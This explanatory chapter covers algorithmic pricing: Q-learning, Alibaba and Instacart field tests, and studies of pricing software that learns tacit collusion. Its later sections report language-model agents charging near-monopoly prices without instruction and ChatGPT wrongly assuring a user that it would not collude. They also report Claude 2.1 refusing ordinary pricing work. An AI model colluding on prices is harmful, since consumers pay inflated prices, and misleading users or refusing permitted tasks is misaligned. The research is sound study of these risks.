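- δ is the discount factor, also between 0 and 1, which sets how much a euro of profit in the next period counts compared with a euro now.

Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95 and the old value is 100. The shop makes a profit of 10, and the best value in the next state is 110. The term in square brackets is 10 + 0.95 × 110 = 114.5. The new value is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 114.5 = 102.175, so the agent now rates this price slightly higher in this situation. The values are much larger than the profit because they include profits from future periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, a steady profit of 5 per period is worth 100.

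Much of the new value comes from another entry in the table, which is itself an estimate and may be wrong. Each update closes only 15% of the gap, so after ten updates the original value still has a weight of about 20%. If the software never charges a price in a given state, it never updates the entry for that price and state. A simple way to keep exploring is to charge the price with the highest value most of the time and a random one in, say, 5% of periods.

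Q-learning doesn't estimate a demand line, so there is no *b* or price elasticity for a manager to check against experience. The table can also get very big. Ten stock levels, 12 months and 20 prices make 2,400 entries, and each further feature multiplies that number. Large systems therefore replace the table with a neural network, called a *deep Q-network*, that estimates the values. The formula works best when the market behaves consistently, and it may not if rivals' software is learning at the same time.

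### Searching for hyperparameters

The agent uses α and δ in its update formula but doesn't learn them. A person can set these hyperparameters by hand or use an automated search. The simplest search works much like choosing λ for the lasso. The person lists candidate values, and the software trains and scores an agent for every combination. Five values for each of four hyperparameters would mean training 625 agents. A random search saves time by trying only some of the combinations. *Bayesian optimisation* uses the scores so far to predict which combination is worth trying next.

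In *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) at Alibaba, the Chinese company that owns the online marketplace Tmall, compared agents that divided each product's price range into 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 steps. With too few steps the agent can't choose a price precisely, and with too many it has no past data on most of them. They trained the agents on 59 days of records for more than 40,000 everyday products and tested them on the 60th day. The agents with 100 steps did best.

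Old records cover only the prices that Alibaba really charged, so Liu and colleagues counted only the cases in which the agent's price was close to the real one. As a result, a search can't credit an agent for a good price that nobody has tried. The best of several hundred scores will also be partly due to luck, especially if the test covers only one day.

People also decide what the score measures and over what period. If a search rewards profit over two weeks, it may favour agents that raise prices on regular customers who need a month to find another shop. After talking to pricing managers, staff at Alibaba decided to change prices once a day, because more frequent changes could damage a product's image. They also kept each price between the product's lowest and highest past prices.

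The engineers had the agent maximise revenue per visitor, because total revenue on Tmall depended heavily on how many people happened to visit a product's page. This suited luxury goods, for which revenue per visitor tended to rise when the price fell (a correlation of −0.57). For everyday goods the correlation was only 0.15, and revenue per visitor varied too much for the agent to learn from it reliably. For those products, they instead rewarded the agent for the *change* in revenue per visitor since an earlier day.

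### Alibaba's experiment

From July 2018 the agents set real prices for thousands of products on Tmall. Alibaba had no realistic simulator of its market, and an untrained agent could have lost a lot of money quickly, so the engineers first trained the agents on past prices set by specialists and written rules. The engineers believed it was illegal to show customers different prices for the same product at the same time, so they compared products priced by an agent with similar products priced by managers, rather than comparing customers.

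The first test covered a clearance sale of luxury goods, mainly handbags and clothes, with about ten of each in stock. An agent chose discounts for 500 products, and managers priced 2,000 similar ones. In the 15 days before the sale, the two groups performed similarly. During the 15 days of the sale, revenue per visitor averaged 0.22 for the agent's products and 0.16 for the managers', on a scale that hides the actual amounts. On a separate scale for profit per visitor, the agent averaged 0.16 and the managers −0.04, because the managers increased sales partly by pricing below cost. The agent also sold at a loss on one day, the 26th, but revenue and profit were higher for the rest of the sale.

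In the second test, an agent priced 1,000 everyday products for 30 days, and managers priced 3,000 similar ones. Compared with the same time a year earlier, revenue per visitor grew 5.10 times as much on the agent's products as on the managers'. For example, if it grew by 1% on the managers' products, it grew by about 5% on the agent's. In another 30-day test, this ratio was 6.07 for an agent that could choose an exact price and 5.03 for one that chose from 100 steps.

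The managers in the second test had far too many products to look after. They usually set prices at the start of the month and later changed the prices of some products that were selling poorly. Some of the agent's advantage may therefore come from repricing every day, which a written rule could also do. The engineers all worked for Alibaba and matched the products instead of assigning them at random.

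*Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019) reports a smaller Alibaba experiment that did use random assignment. It covered 390 slow-selling products from Tmall's supermarket. A learning algorithm priced 40 of them, chosen at random, within the price range of the previous 30 days. Revenue per customer grew more for those 40 than for the others on 26 of the 30 days.

### More recent field tests

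Newer tests are often much larger, and many are *A/B tests*, which randomly divide customers or products between two versions of a system. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) describes 23 A/B tests, run in twelve European countries, that compared an online retailer's algorithm with manual pricing. The algorithm increased sales, revenue and profit, and it now makes most of the retailer's algorithmic pricing decisions for sales campaigns.

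How much a pricing algorithm gains depends partly on what it replaces. *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (2026) compared learned prices with fixed ones in a test covering about 190,000 passengers on 48 routes. Average revenue per passenger was 1.17 Singapore dollars with the learned prices and 1.05 with the fixed ones. These amounts are so small that the products were presumably optional extras, not tickets. The increase was 11.3%, but the 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 22.9%, so the true gain could be quite small.

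*Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) compared a new algorithm with one that a company had already used for about two years. A mid-2024 test randomly split 20 million customers in half. The old algorithm assigned discounts to broad groups of customers, and the new one chose them for each person. Revenue was 4.5% higher with the new algorithm. *Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* reports a test on about 280,000 items in March and April 2026, with smaller gains of 1.2% in sales by value and 1.5% in the platform's commission.

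These results are good evidence that learning systems can earn more for sellers in the short run. The discount test measured revenue over 11 days and the test on 280,000 items lasted 26 days, both too short to tell whether customers who got a worse deal later went elsewhere.

### Instacart's price tests

Exploration means experimenting on customers. If the lamp shop charges one visitor €35 as a test and another €30, the first visitor in effect pays €5 towards the shop's research. Such experiments became a public controversy in the United States in 2025 because of Instacart, which sells groceries online from other companies' stores.

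In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments for retailers and brands. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a store's sales by 1–3%. It also wrote on its website, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." The company said each shopper would see small price changes on only a few products, but these changes would produce a lot of data across many stores.

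Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) tested this from the outside. The think tank worked with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union. In September 2025, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their Instacart baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. The researchers ran five tests, at three Safeway and two Target stores. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 provided records complete enough to analyse.

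About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, DC, had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Differences for whole baskets were smaller because few shoppers got the highest or lowest price on everything. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

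Groundwork Collaborative estimated that such differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, roughly 7% of the $17,424 Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. The gap between the highest and lowest basket totals is also about 7%, so the estimate compares a family that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random and reassigned them from time to time, most families would have lost much less.

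Instacart said that only ten retailers took part, that the tests were short and that most customers saw the standard price. It also said that retailers set their own prices on its platform, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs and tested how high that charge should be.

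### Did the tests use personal data?

Instacart said that it assigned customers to test groups at random, by product category and location, and didn't use personal or demographic data. The researchers' results are consistent with this: they found only small price differences by age, race, gender, income and how often people used Instacart, which could easily be due to chance. Many shoppers also fell into groups that saw identical prices for every item, as one would expect if the software assigned people to test groups. But 193 people across five stores are too few to rule out modest effects, and the researchers didn't collect shopping histories for the Safeway tests.

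Accounts differ partly because Instacart also sells tools that do use customer data. Groundwork Collaborative points to company documents about aiming offers at new customers or people living near a competing store, and about using age, sex and household income in experiments. Instacart said that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. Consumer Reports later cited the investigation in a statement about surveillance pricing. The evidence so far suggests that the price tests were random and that personal data could affect promotions, but outsiders have only Instacart's account of how it assigned the prices.

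Instacart announced on 22 December 2025 that it was ending the tests (Fortune, 2025). It promised that two families shopping for the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores, and Instacart still offers promotions and discounts. The company said the tests had never used personal data or individual shopping behaviour.

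In January 2026, New York's attorney general demanded to know how Instacart had chosen the customers for its pricing experiments, according to Godoy (2026) in *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests*. Instacart said it was complying with the state's law on algorithmic pricing. In October, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Walmart, to explain what data and tools they use to set prices. This is a market study, not a finding that any of them broke the law, according to Faye James (2026) in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. The companies have 45 days from receiving their orders to reply.

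## What do self-learning sellers do to each other's prices?

Suppose a second shop sells a similar lamp and, like the first, uses software that learns to set prices. Each system's prices affect the sales the other learns from, and both shops can end up charging more than they could sustain under ordinary competition.

### Why a high price can last

Say that each shop buys its lamps for €10 and sells

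q = 70 − 2p + r

lamps a week, where *p* is its own price and *r* is the other shop's price. If the other shop charges €30, this becomes the earlier demand line, q = 100 − 2p, and the most profitable reply is also €30. With both at €30, each earns €800 a week and neither can gain by changing its price alone. Economists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, and they use it as the competitive benchmark.

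If both shops charged €40, each would earn €900. But one of them could cut its price to €32.50 and earn €1,012.50, while the other's profit fell to €675. The high price can last only if a shop that cuts it loses profit later. If both shops charged €30 for the two weeks after a cut and then returned to €40, the shop that cut first would gain €112.50 in the first week and lose €100 in each of the next two. When firms keep prices high in this way without an agreement, economists call it *tacit collusion*.

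A Q-learning agent could learn such a pattern by trial and error if its state includes last week's prices. If the other shop's software has usually responded to a cut by lowering its own price, the agent assigns a lower value to cutting and stops doing it. Nobody at either shop has to choose this policy or know about it.

### An experiment with two learning sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers with the same costs offered similar products and a Q-learning agent set each seller's price. The agents could choose from 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price (the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit). With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

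Each agent's memory held only the two prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, this gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 values. The agents did not communicate and started with no information about the market. They charged random prices at first, and the chance of a random price then fell steadily. A session ended once neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. The economists ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

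They measured the result by the *profit gain*:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is a seller's average profit at the end, πᴺ is the competitive profit and πᴹ is the monopoly profit. The gain is 0% under competition and 100% under a perfect cartel, so a lamp shop earning €885 would have a gain of 85%. The average gain in the main version of the experiment was also 85%. Other settings for learning and exploration gave averages between 70% and 90%. With settings in the middle of the range, the sellers took about 850,000 periods on average to reach a stable policy.

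High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the agents might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. The economists therefore took control of one agent after its policy had settled and forced it to undercut the other for one period. In the next period the other agent cut its price too. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the second agent's price typically fell to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the agent forced to undercut ended up worse off.

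This looks like collusion because it resembles the lamp shops' pattern, in which a short price war cancels the gain from undercutting and the high price then returns. Two other results also suggested collusion. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which would be odd if they were just drifting back to their earlier levels. And profits were close to the competitive level when the agents cared little about the future, or had no memory and so could not respond to a cut. With a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95, the profit gain was only 16%, and the gaps between the 15 prices could alone account for a gain of about 12%.

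Klein reported in 2021 that Q-learning sellers that take turns setting prices also learned to charge high prices and respond to price cuts, although the outcome depended on how many prices they could choose from. Calvano and colleagues warn that taking turns may make coordination easier, because each seller cannot change its price while the other responds.

### How the learning settings change the price

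Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration faded. Profits tended to be highest when the learning rate was low and exploration lasted a long time, but they fell when the rate was too low or exploration lasted too long. A high learning rate makes an agent forget old results quickly, which is a problem while the other agent is still charging random prices. In the main version, about two-thirds of prices were still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2% after a million.

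Collusion can be prevented if agents never stop exploring. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Abada and colleagues found no collusion between Q-learning agents that explored enough. An agent can hardly learn to keep its price high if its rival often changes price at random.

Prices also depend on which of its profit estimates an agent updates. Asker and colleagues studied agents designed to maximize only immediate profit. When these agents also calculated what they would have earned at every other price and updated all their estimates at once, prices fell to the competitive level. Prices stayed higher when the agents updated only the estimate for the price they had charged.

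The people who choose these hyperparameters may be thinking only about how well the software learns. But a firm that searches automatically for the most profitable ones could unintentionally choose values that favour high prices.

### Did the agents learn to punish?

The main dispute is about what the forced price cut proves. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and found similarly high prices and the same response to a cut. Then they switched off learning and forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other agent responded by cutting its price, and the same price war and recovery followed.

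Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same simulated market. A cartel has little reason to punish a member for charging more. Such punishment can still, in theory, be part of a stable collusive arrangement, but Epivent and Lambin knew of no human cartel that used it.

The return to high prices may not be evidence of cooperation either. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the agents ended up at the same long-run prices, or the same cycle of prices, from any of the 225 possible price combinations. Calvano and colleagues found almost the same thing in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that such a pair would return to high prices after any disturbance, so the recovery can't show that the agents were responding to cheating.

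They also calculated the best possible response to each agent's fixed policy, whereas earlier tests had mostly tried a single price cut. The single cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best response raised profit by 17.5% on average. On this evidence, the price war is too weak to deter a seller that knows the best response. Prices stayed high because the agents had stopped experimenting and never found the better strategy.

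Calvano and colleagues reported much smaller losses, averaging only 0.2%. In about half of their sessions, both agents were making the best response to each other at the prices they actually charged. Part of the difference may come from how the losses were measured, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the earlier figures as losses from a single step. Training also differed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their agents for a fixed two million periods, restarting from random prices every 10,000 periods, and trained only five further pairs under rules like those Calvano and colleagues used.

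In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues defended the 2020 result as genuine collusion, citing the price wars and the effect of the discount factor. They contrasted it with "spurious" high prices, which appear when an agent starts with unrealistically high values in its table. Den Boer and colleagues showed that sellers without a punishment scheme can produce the same price war and recovery, and concluded that a proper test has to check every possible deviation.

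I find the newer tests more convincing on this point because a threat is weak if it fails against the best response.

Customers pay the same high price either way, but the difference matters more to anyone trying to bring prices down. Extra experimentation might end high prices that last only because neither agent tries a better strategy, but it would work less well against sellers that had learned an effective threat.

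### High prices without punishment

Software can also arrive at high prices by misestimating how its own price affects sales. Suppose neither lamp shop's system records the other shop's price, and the two happen to raise and lower their prices together. Then *r* always equals *p*, and the sales records of both shops follow the line q = 70 − p. Each system estimates that its shop would lose one sale a week for each extra euro, when a shop raising its price alone would lose two. The best price for that line is €40, the same price a cartel would choose. If the two prices moved independently, both systems would estimate the effect correctly and settle at €30.

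*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* describes simulations by Hansen and colleagues in which sellers used bandit methods that could not punish rivals. The sellers sometimes explored prices in step and ended up charging more than the competitive price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that even simpler software can produce the same result. Each firm tries random prices for a while, fits a demand model that leaves out its rivals, and then charges the price that looks best under that model. Prices can end up above the competitive level even if the firms aren't exactly synchronised.

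Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, doubt that such prices would last. They simulated sellers that ignore each other's prices and experiment less and less over time. With identical settings, one run ended near the competitive price, another near the cartel price and a third in between. Most runs ended above the competitive price when both sellers reduced their experiments at the same pace, but prices clustered around the competitive price when the paces differed.

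A seller that varies its prices much more than its rivals can estimate its own demand better and respond better to their prices. This gives the rivals a reason to experiment more too. Wu and Zeevi prove that if all sellers keep experimenting strongly enough, prices converge to the competitive level, although the experiments keep costing them money. Sellers that include rivals' prices in their models avoid that cost and earn more in the long run, whatever the others do. Wu and Zeevi therefore describe the high prices as "failures to learn" and expect sellers to switch to the better model.

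The argument is strong against collusion by misreading, but it doesn't settle the dispute about punishment. Even the better-informed sellers in the model forecast a rival's price from its past average and maximise revenue for the next period only. They don't account for how the rival will react, so they could not learn to keep prices high to avoid a price war. The model also assumes that demand is linear.

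### Would it happen in a real market?

One objection to all these simulations is that learning takes too long. If prices change once an hour, 850,000 periods of learning take about 97 years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise well before the agents settle, and that Q-learning is slow by design because it updates one value at a time.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a newer algorithm that uses neural networks, so each result also changes its estimates for similar prices. The algorithm could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one period an hour. In 36% of simulations, a seller could not increase its profit by cutting its price for one period. In the others, the gain was usually on the order of hundredths of a percent. Six years is still a long time for a shop to wait, and a test of one-period cuts can miss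 longer deviations that are more profitable.

Firms could save time by training their agents in a simulation, where a session takes seconds, but the agents would then face rivals they had never trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. With further learning, it mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with learning switched off, and 80% of the price increase disappeared. The one exception Eschenbaum and colleagues found was agents that remembered only their own last price, which could keep prices high with unfamiliar partners.

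Different software doesn't necessarily help customers, which weakens another objection, that real rivals rarely use identical software. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, found that a seller with a fixed rule often earned more against a learning rival than it would have earned by learning too. Because the rule doesn't change, the learning agent can work out that high prices are profitable. Simple rules raised prices in simulated markets with up to five sellers. When the products were close substitutes, prices instead repeatedly fell as sellers undercut each other, then rose suddenly.

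Real markets are also messier than two identical sellers facing steady demand. Calvano and colleagues changed their market in several ways:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Main version | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost cut by half | 76% |
| Demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

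They made these changes one at a time, so the effect of several together is unknown. They also didn't test lasting changes in one seller's costs that its rival can't see. Such changes would make it hard for the rival to tell a price cut that reflects lower costs from an attempt to undercut. There is also little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. In March 2026 the CMA wrote that the field had "no overall consensus" and cited only two real-world studies, one of German petrol stations and one of sellers on Amazon.

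### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market*, used this data to study what happened when pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from how prices behaved.

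Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain how the economists identified adopters. For each station, they looked for the week with the sharpest change in each of four measures: how many times a day it changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

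Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers, so the economists predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had. A brand's head office may help its stations pay for software, but it probably doesn't base that decision on one station's manager. The method assumes that the brand's decision affects a station's margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, only through the software. On that assumption, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

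Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. If the software merely predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations without any. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station adopted it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* gives 28% for markets with two stations, citing the 2024 version of the study.

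The 2021 working paper, which used three signs of adoption instead of four, found that in markets with two stations, margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both had adopted the software. Each station also became more likely to respond to the other's price cuts with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow increases. Both patterns fit software that gradually learns that undercutting is unprofitable.

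However, a year of hourly prices is fewer than 9,000 periods, so agents that learned as slowly as those in the 2020 experiment could not have done this from scratch. The software may have learned faster or trained on older data, or something else may explain the delay. Rival stations may also have used the same supplier, which could have coordinated their prices without either station's software learning to do so. The economists couldn't see which product a station used.

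### Sellers on Amazon

Musolff's research on Amazon shows that prices can rise even when the software doesn't learn. He used records from a company that reprices products for sellers, including 1.3 billion notifications from August 2018 to March 2020. For most products on Amazon, one seller's offer gets the main purchase buttons, and it is usually one of the cheapest. When sellers first switched on the repricing tool, their prices fell by about 5%, and their offers got those buttons more often.

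If every seller undercuts the others, prices soon reach the lowest level the sellers allow. Some sellers therefore used rules that periodically raised their price back to a high level, often at night when few people were shopping. Musolff could measure the effect because the company's system was sometimes overloaded and skipped a planned increase. On days when the increase went ahead, the seller's own price was about 8% higher, and the price behind the main buttons was 1.9% higher. Competitors' prices were 1.2% higher on average because their undercutting rules followed the increase. In his model, a seller that periodically raises its price in this way and a rival that always undercuts can keep the average price close to the monopoly level.

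The sellers chose how far to undercut and what to do when the price reached its minimum. Musolff could see which rules the company's clients used, but these were written rules, so his results reveal little about what a self-learning agent would do. In Germany, the suppliers described their software as using machine learning, but the economists never saw the code, so they could not check whether it had learned to respond to price cuts or had followed a rule from the start. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software that petrol stations use, which would at least show whether neighbouring stations have the same supplier.

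## What changes when a language model sets the price?

The Q-learning agents in the simulated markets had to learn for hundreds of thousands of periods. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, comes trained. Its developer has taught it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, and then to give answers people find useful. A shop can describe the pricing task in ordinary English and get its first price a minute later.

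### From a block of text to a price

Suppose the lamp shop uses a language model to set its price. Once a week, the shop's software sends the model a *prompt*, a block of text that starts with instructions, such as to maximise long-run profit. The rest of the prompt gives the lamp's cost, the shop's past prices, sales and profits, the other shop's past prices, and notes the model wrote the week before. The model writes out its reasoning, updates the notes and gives a price, which the software extracts from the text and charges. Some agents can also use tools to search the web, check stock levels or run a calculation before answering.

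The model's parameters don't change while it works for the shop, so anything it learns about this market has to be in the sales history or the notes. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put an agent based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in a simulated market with no competitors. The agent found the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it could read its earlier notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after each round.

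A language model has no fixed list of features. With the lasso, anyone could look up which inputs had a nonzero coefficient. A language model may base this week's price on the rival's last price and next week's on a line in its notes about Christmas. If it can search the web, it may also use information that nobody at the shop collected. Its output is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce €30 one time and €32 the next.

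The wording of the instructions acts partly as a parameter, because changing it changes the price, but no number shows how strongly each sentence affects the price.

### Two prompts, two price levels

Fish and colleagues put two of these agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 periods. The agents saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. They couldn't communicate, and nothing in the prompt revealed that the competitor was also software. The researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that could reliably set prices for a single seller. One of the others, Claude 2.1, refused to continue in two of its three runs, once because its advice might "manipulate prices".

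The researchers told all the agents to put long-run profit first and to explore many pricing strategies, then varied the rest of the opening paragraph. The *profit wording* included a reminder to "not take actions which undermine profitability". The *undercutting wording* allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned collusion, price wars or punishing a rival.

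Over the last 50 periods of 21 runs with each wording, both pairs of agents charged more than the competitive price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.69. With the profit wording, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to those of a monopoly. At one price change an hour, 300 periods take less than two weeks.

The undercutting wording changed how the agents acted on a fact they could already state, that a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether this was true, the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20 with either wording.

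The effect of a sentence in a prompt is difficult to predict. The researchers rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that profit now is always better than profit later, which in theory should make it harder to keep prices high. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. When one agent had the profit prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price, and the one with the undercutting prompt earned more. Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly and when the two products differed in quality.

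The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, repeats the test of the profit wording with GPT-5.2, a model released two years after the original experiment. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Each seller earned about 27.2 per period, roughly 43% of the way from the competitive profit of 22.3 to the monopoly profit of 33.8. GPT-5.2 therefore still overcharged, but it was further from a perfect cartel than GPT-4, which earned 28.6 even with the undercutting wording. A follow-up by the same researchers found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

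A shopkeeper who asked a language model about collusion beforehand could be misled. In October 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it would not.

### Price wars in the notes

Unlike Q-learning agents, language-model agents leave a written plan for every period. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. By an automated measure of meaning, 221 of these were about avoiding one, and about 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit wording.

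A model's stated reasons may have little to do with its output, so the researchers tested whether the plans affected prices. They rewound the simulations to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war", erased its other notes and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the notes may also have affected prices, but it can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. These shifts are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the monopoly and competitive prices, so concern about price wars probably explains only part of the overcharge.

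The language-model agents also reacted slightly to each other's prices. If one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other typically charged about 0.01 less in the next period with the profit wording, and about 0.002 less with the undercutting wording. The Q-learning agents responded to a forced cut by lowering their prices by more than 0.20. The researchers describe the language-model agents' pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, but such a mild response would hardly deter a seller that tried cutting its price. An agent trained on many accounts of ruinous price wars may not try. If so, the high prices would resemble those of the Q-learning agents that had stopped experimenting and never found the better strategy.

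### Bigger and more varied markets

In most of these runs, the two sellers used the same model with the same instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that real competitors differ in ways that make high prices harder to sustain. They begin with a simple theory. Two sellers charge a high price until one of them cuts it, and then both charge the competitive price forever. The high price lasts only if each seller's discount factor δ, the weight it gives to the next period's profit, is at least

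δ* = (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)]

Here *C* is the profit when both sellers charge the high price, *N* is the competitive profit, *D* is the profit from cutting the price while the other seller keeps it high, and ρ is the chance that the other seller notices the cut.

The two lamp shops earned €900 each at €40 and €800 each at €30. A shop that dropped to €30 while the other stayed at €40 would sell 50 lamps and earn €1,000. If the other shop always notices, δ* is 100/200, or 0.5. If it notices only half the time, δ* rises to 100/150, or about 0.67. In theory, then, collusion is harder when a seller is impatient or can't see its rival's prices.

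Keppo and colleagues tested this in the same simulated market, mainly with a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model. They set an agent's patience by writing the discount factor into its prompt. For most combinations, they ran ten simulations of up to 1,000 periods. They also repeated some combinations five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table gives the final price relative to the competitive price of 1.47.

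| Pair of agents | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, but one can't see the other's prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both interested only in immediate profit | About 0% | −29% |

Differences between the agents lowered prices with both models. With GPT-5-mini, though, prices were so high to begin with that the mixed pairs still charged at least a third more than the competitive price. In the bottom row, two sellers that maximize only immediate profit should end up at the competitive price, but GPT-5-mini went far below it, almost to cost. Some of its low prices may therefore reflect poor pricing rather than competition.

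Mixing types of software had a larger effect. When a DeepSeek agent faced a trained Q-learning agent, they never settled on a shared price, and prices ended 2% above the competitive level, or 8% if the Q-learning agent kept learning. Mixing a large and a small language model made almost no difference. The larger model held its price fairly steady, the smaller one gradually followed, and prices ended 21% above the competitive level.

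Keppo and colleagues also added sellers, and they report that the price premium rose to 36% with three and then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. But they measured all of these against 1.47, the competitive price for *two* sellers. Competition lowers that price as sellers join. If the other settings stayed the same, their demand formula gives the following benchmarks:

| Sellers | Final price | Competitive price for that number | Difference |
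|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

The three sellers charged 2.00, exactly what a monopolist owning all three would charge, although a language model might also choose 2.00 because it is a round number. The five sellers never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods, so Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion failed. Having more sellers did make coordination harder, but even the lowest of the five final prices was, on average, about 15% above the competitive price.

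### Can instructions or market design prevent it?

When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini not to collude, without explaining how to avoid it, the price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04. Cost in this market is 1, so each seller would earn only about a tenth of the competitive profit. A shop owner would therefore have good reason to delete the instruction, and the researchers doubt that an authority could check whether it was there.

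In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) compared a warning with two other remedies. He first repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit wording again produced higher prices than the undercutting wording, but the effect was weaker than with GPT-4. Average prices with the undercutting wording were slightly below the competitive level. He then ran each remedy seven times with each wording.

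With the profit wording and no remedy, the average price was 1.73. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market reduced it to 1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. The second remedy imitated the damages that a cartel might have to pay. The simulation added up each seller's overcharges, multiplied the total by a probability of detection that rose with the market price, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The agents saw their lower profits but never the formula. Their average price fell to 1.51, and the gap between the two wordings was no longer statistically significant.

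Adding a third seller had the largest effect. The new seller charged random prices around 1.47, but the average price of the two language-model sellers dropped to 1.33, below the new competitive level of 1.38. Part of this drop is ordinary competition for customers, and an authority can't easily add a shop to a market. The damages scheme would also be hard to apply, because real authorities would have to estimate the competitive price, which the simulation could calculate from a formula. A mistake in that estimate would penalise sellers for having high costs.

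### Simulated shops that can email each other

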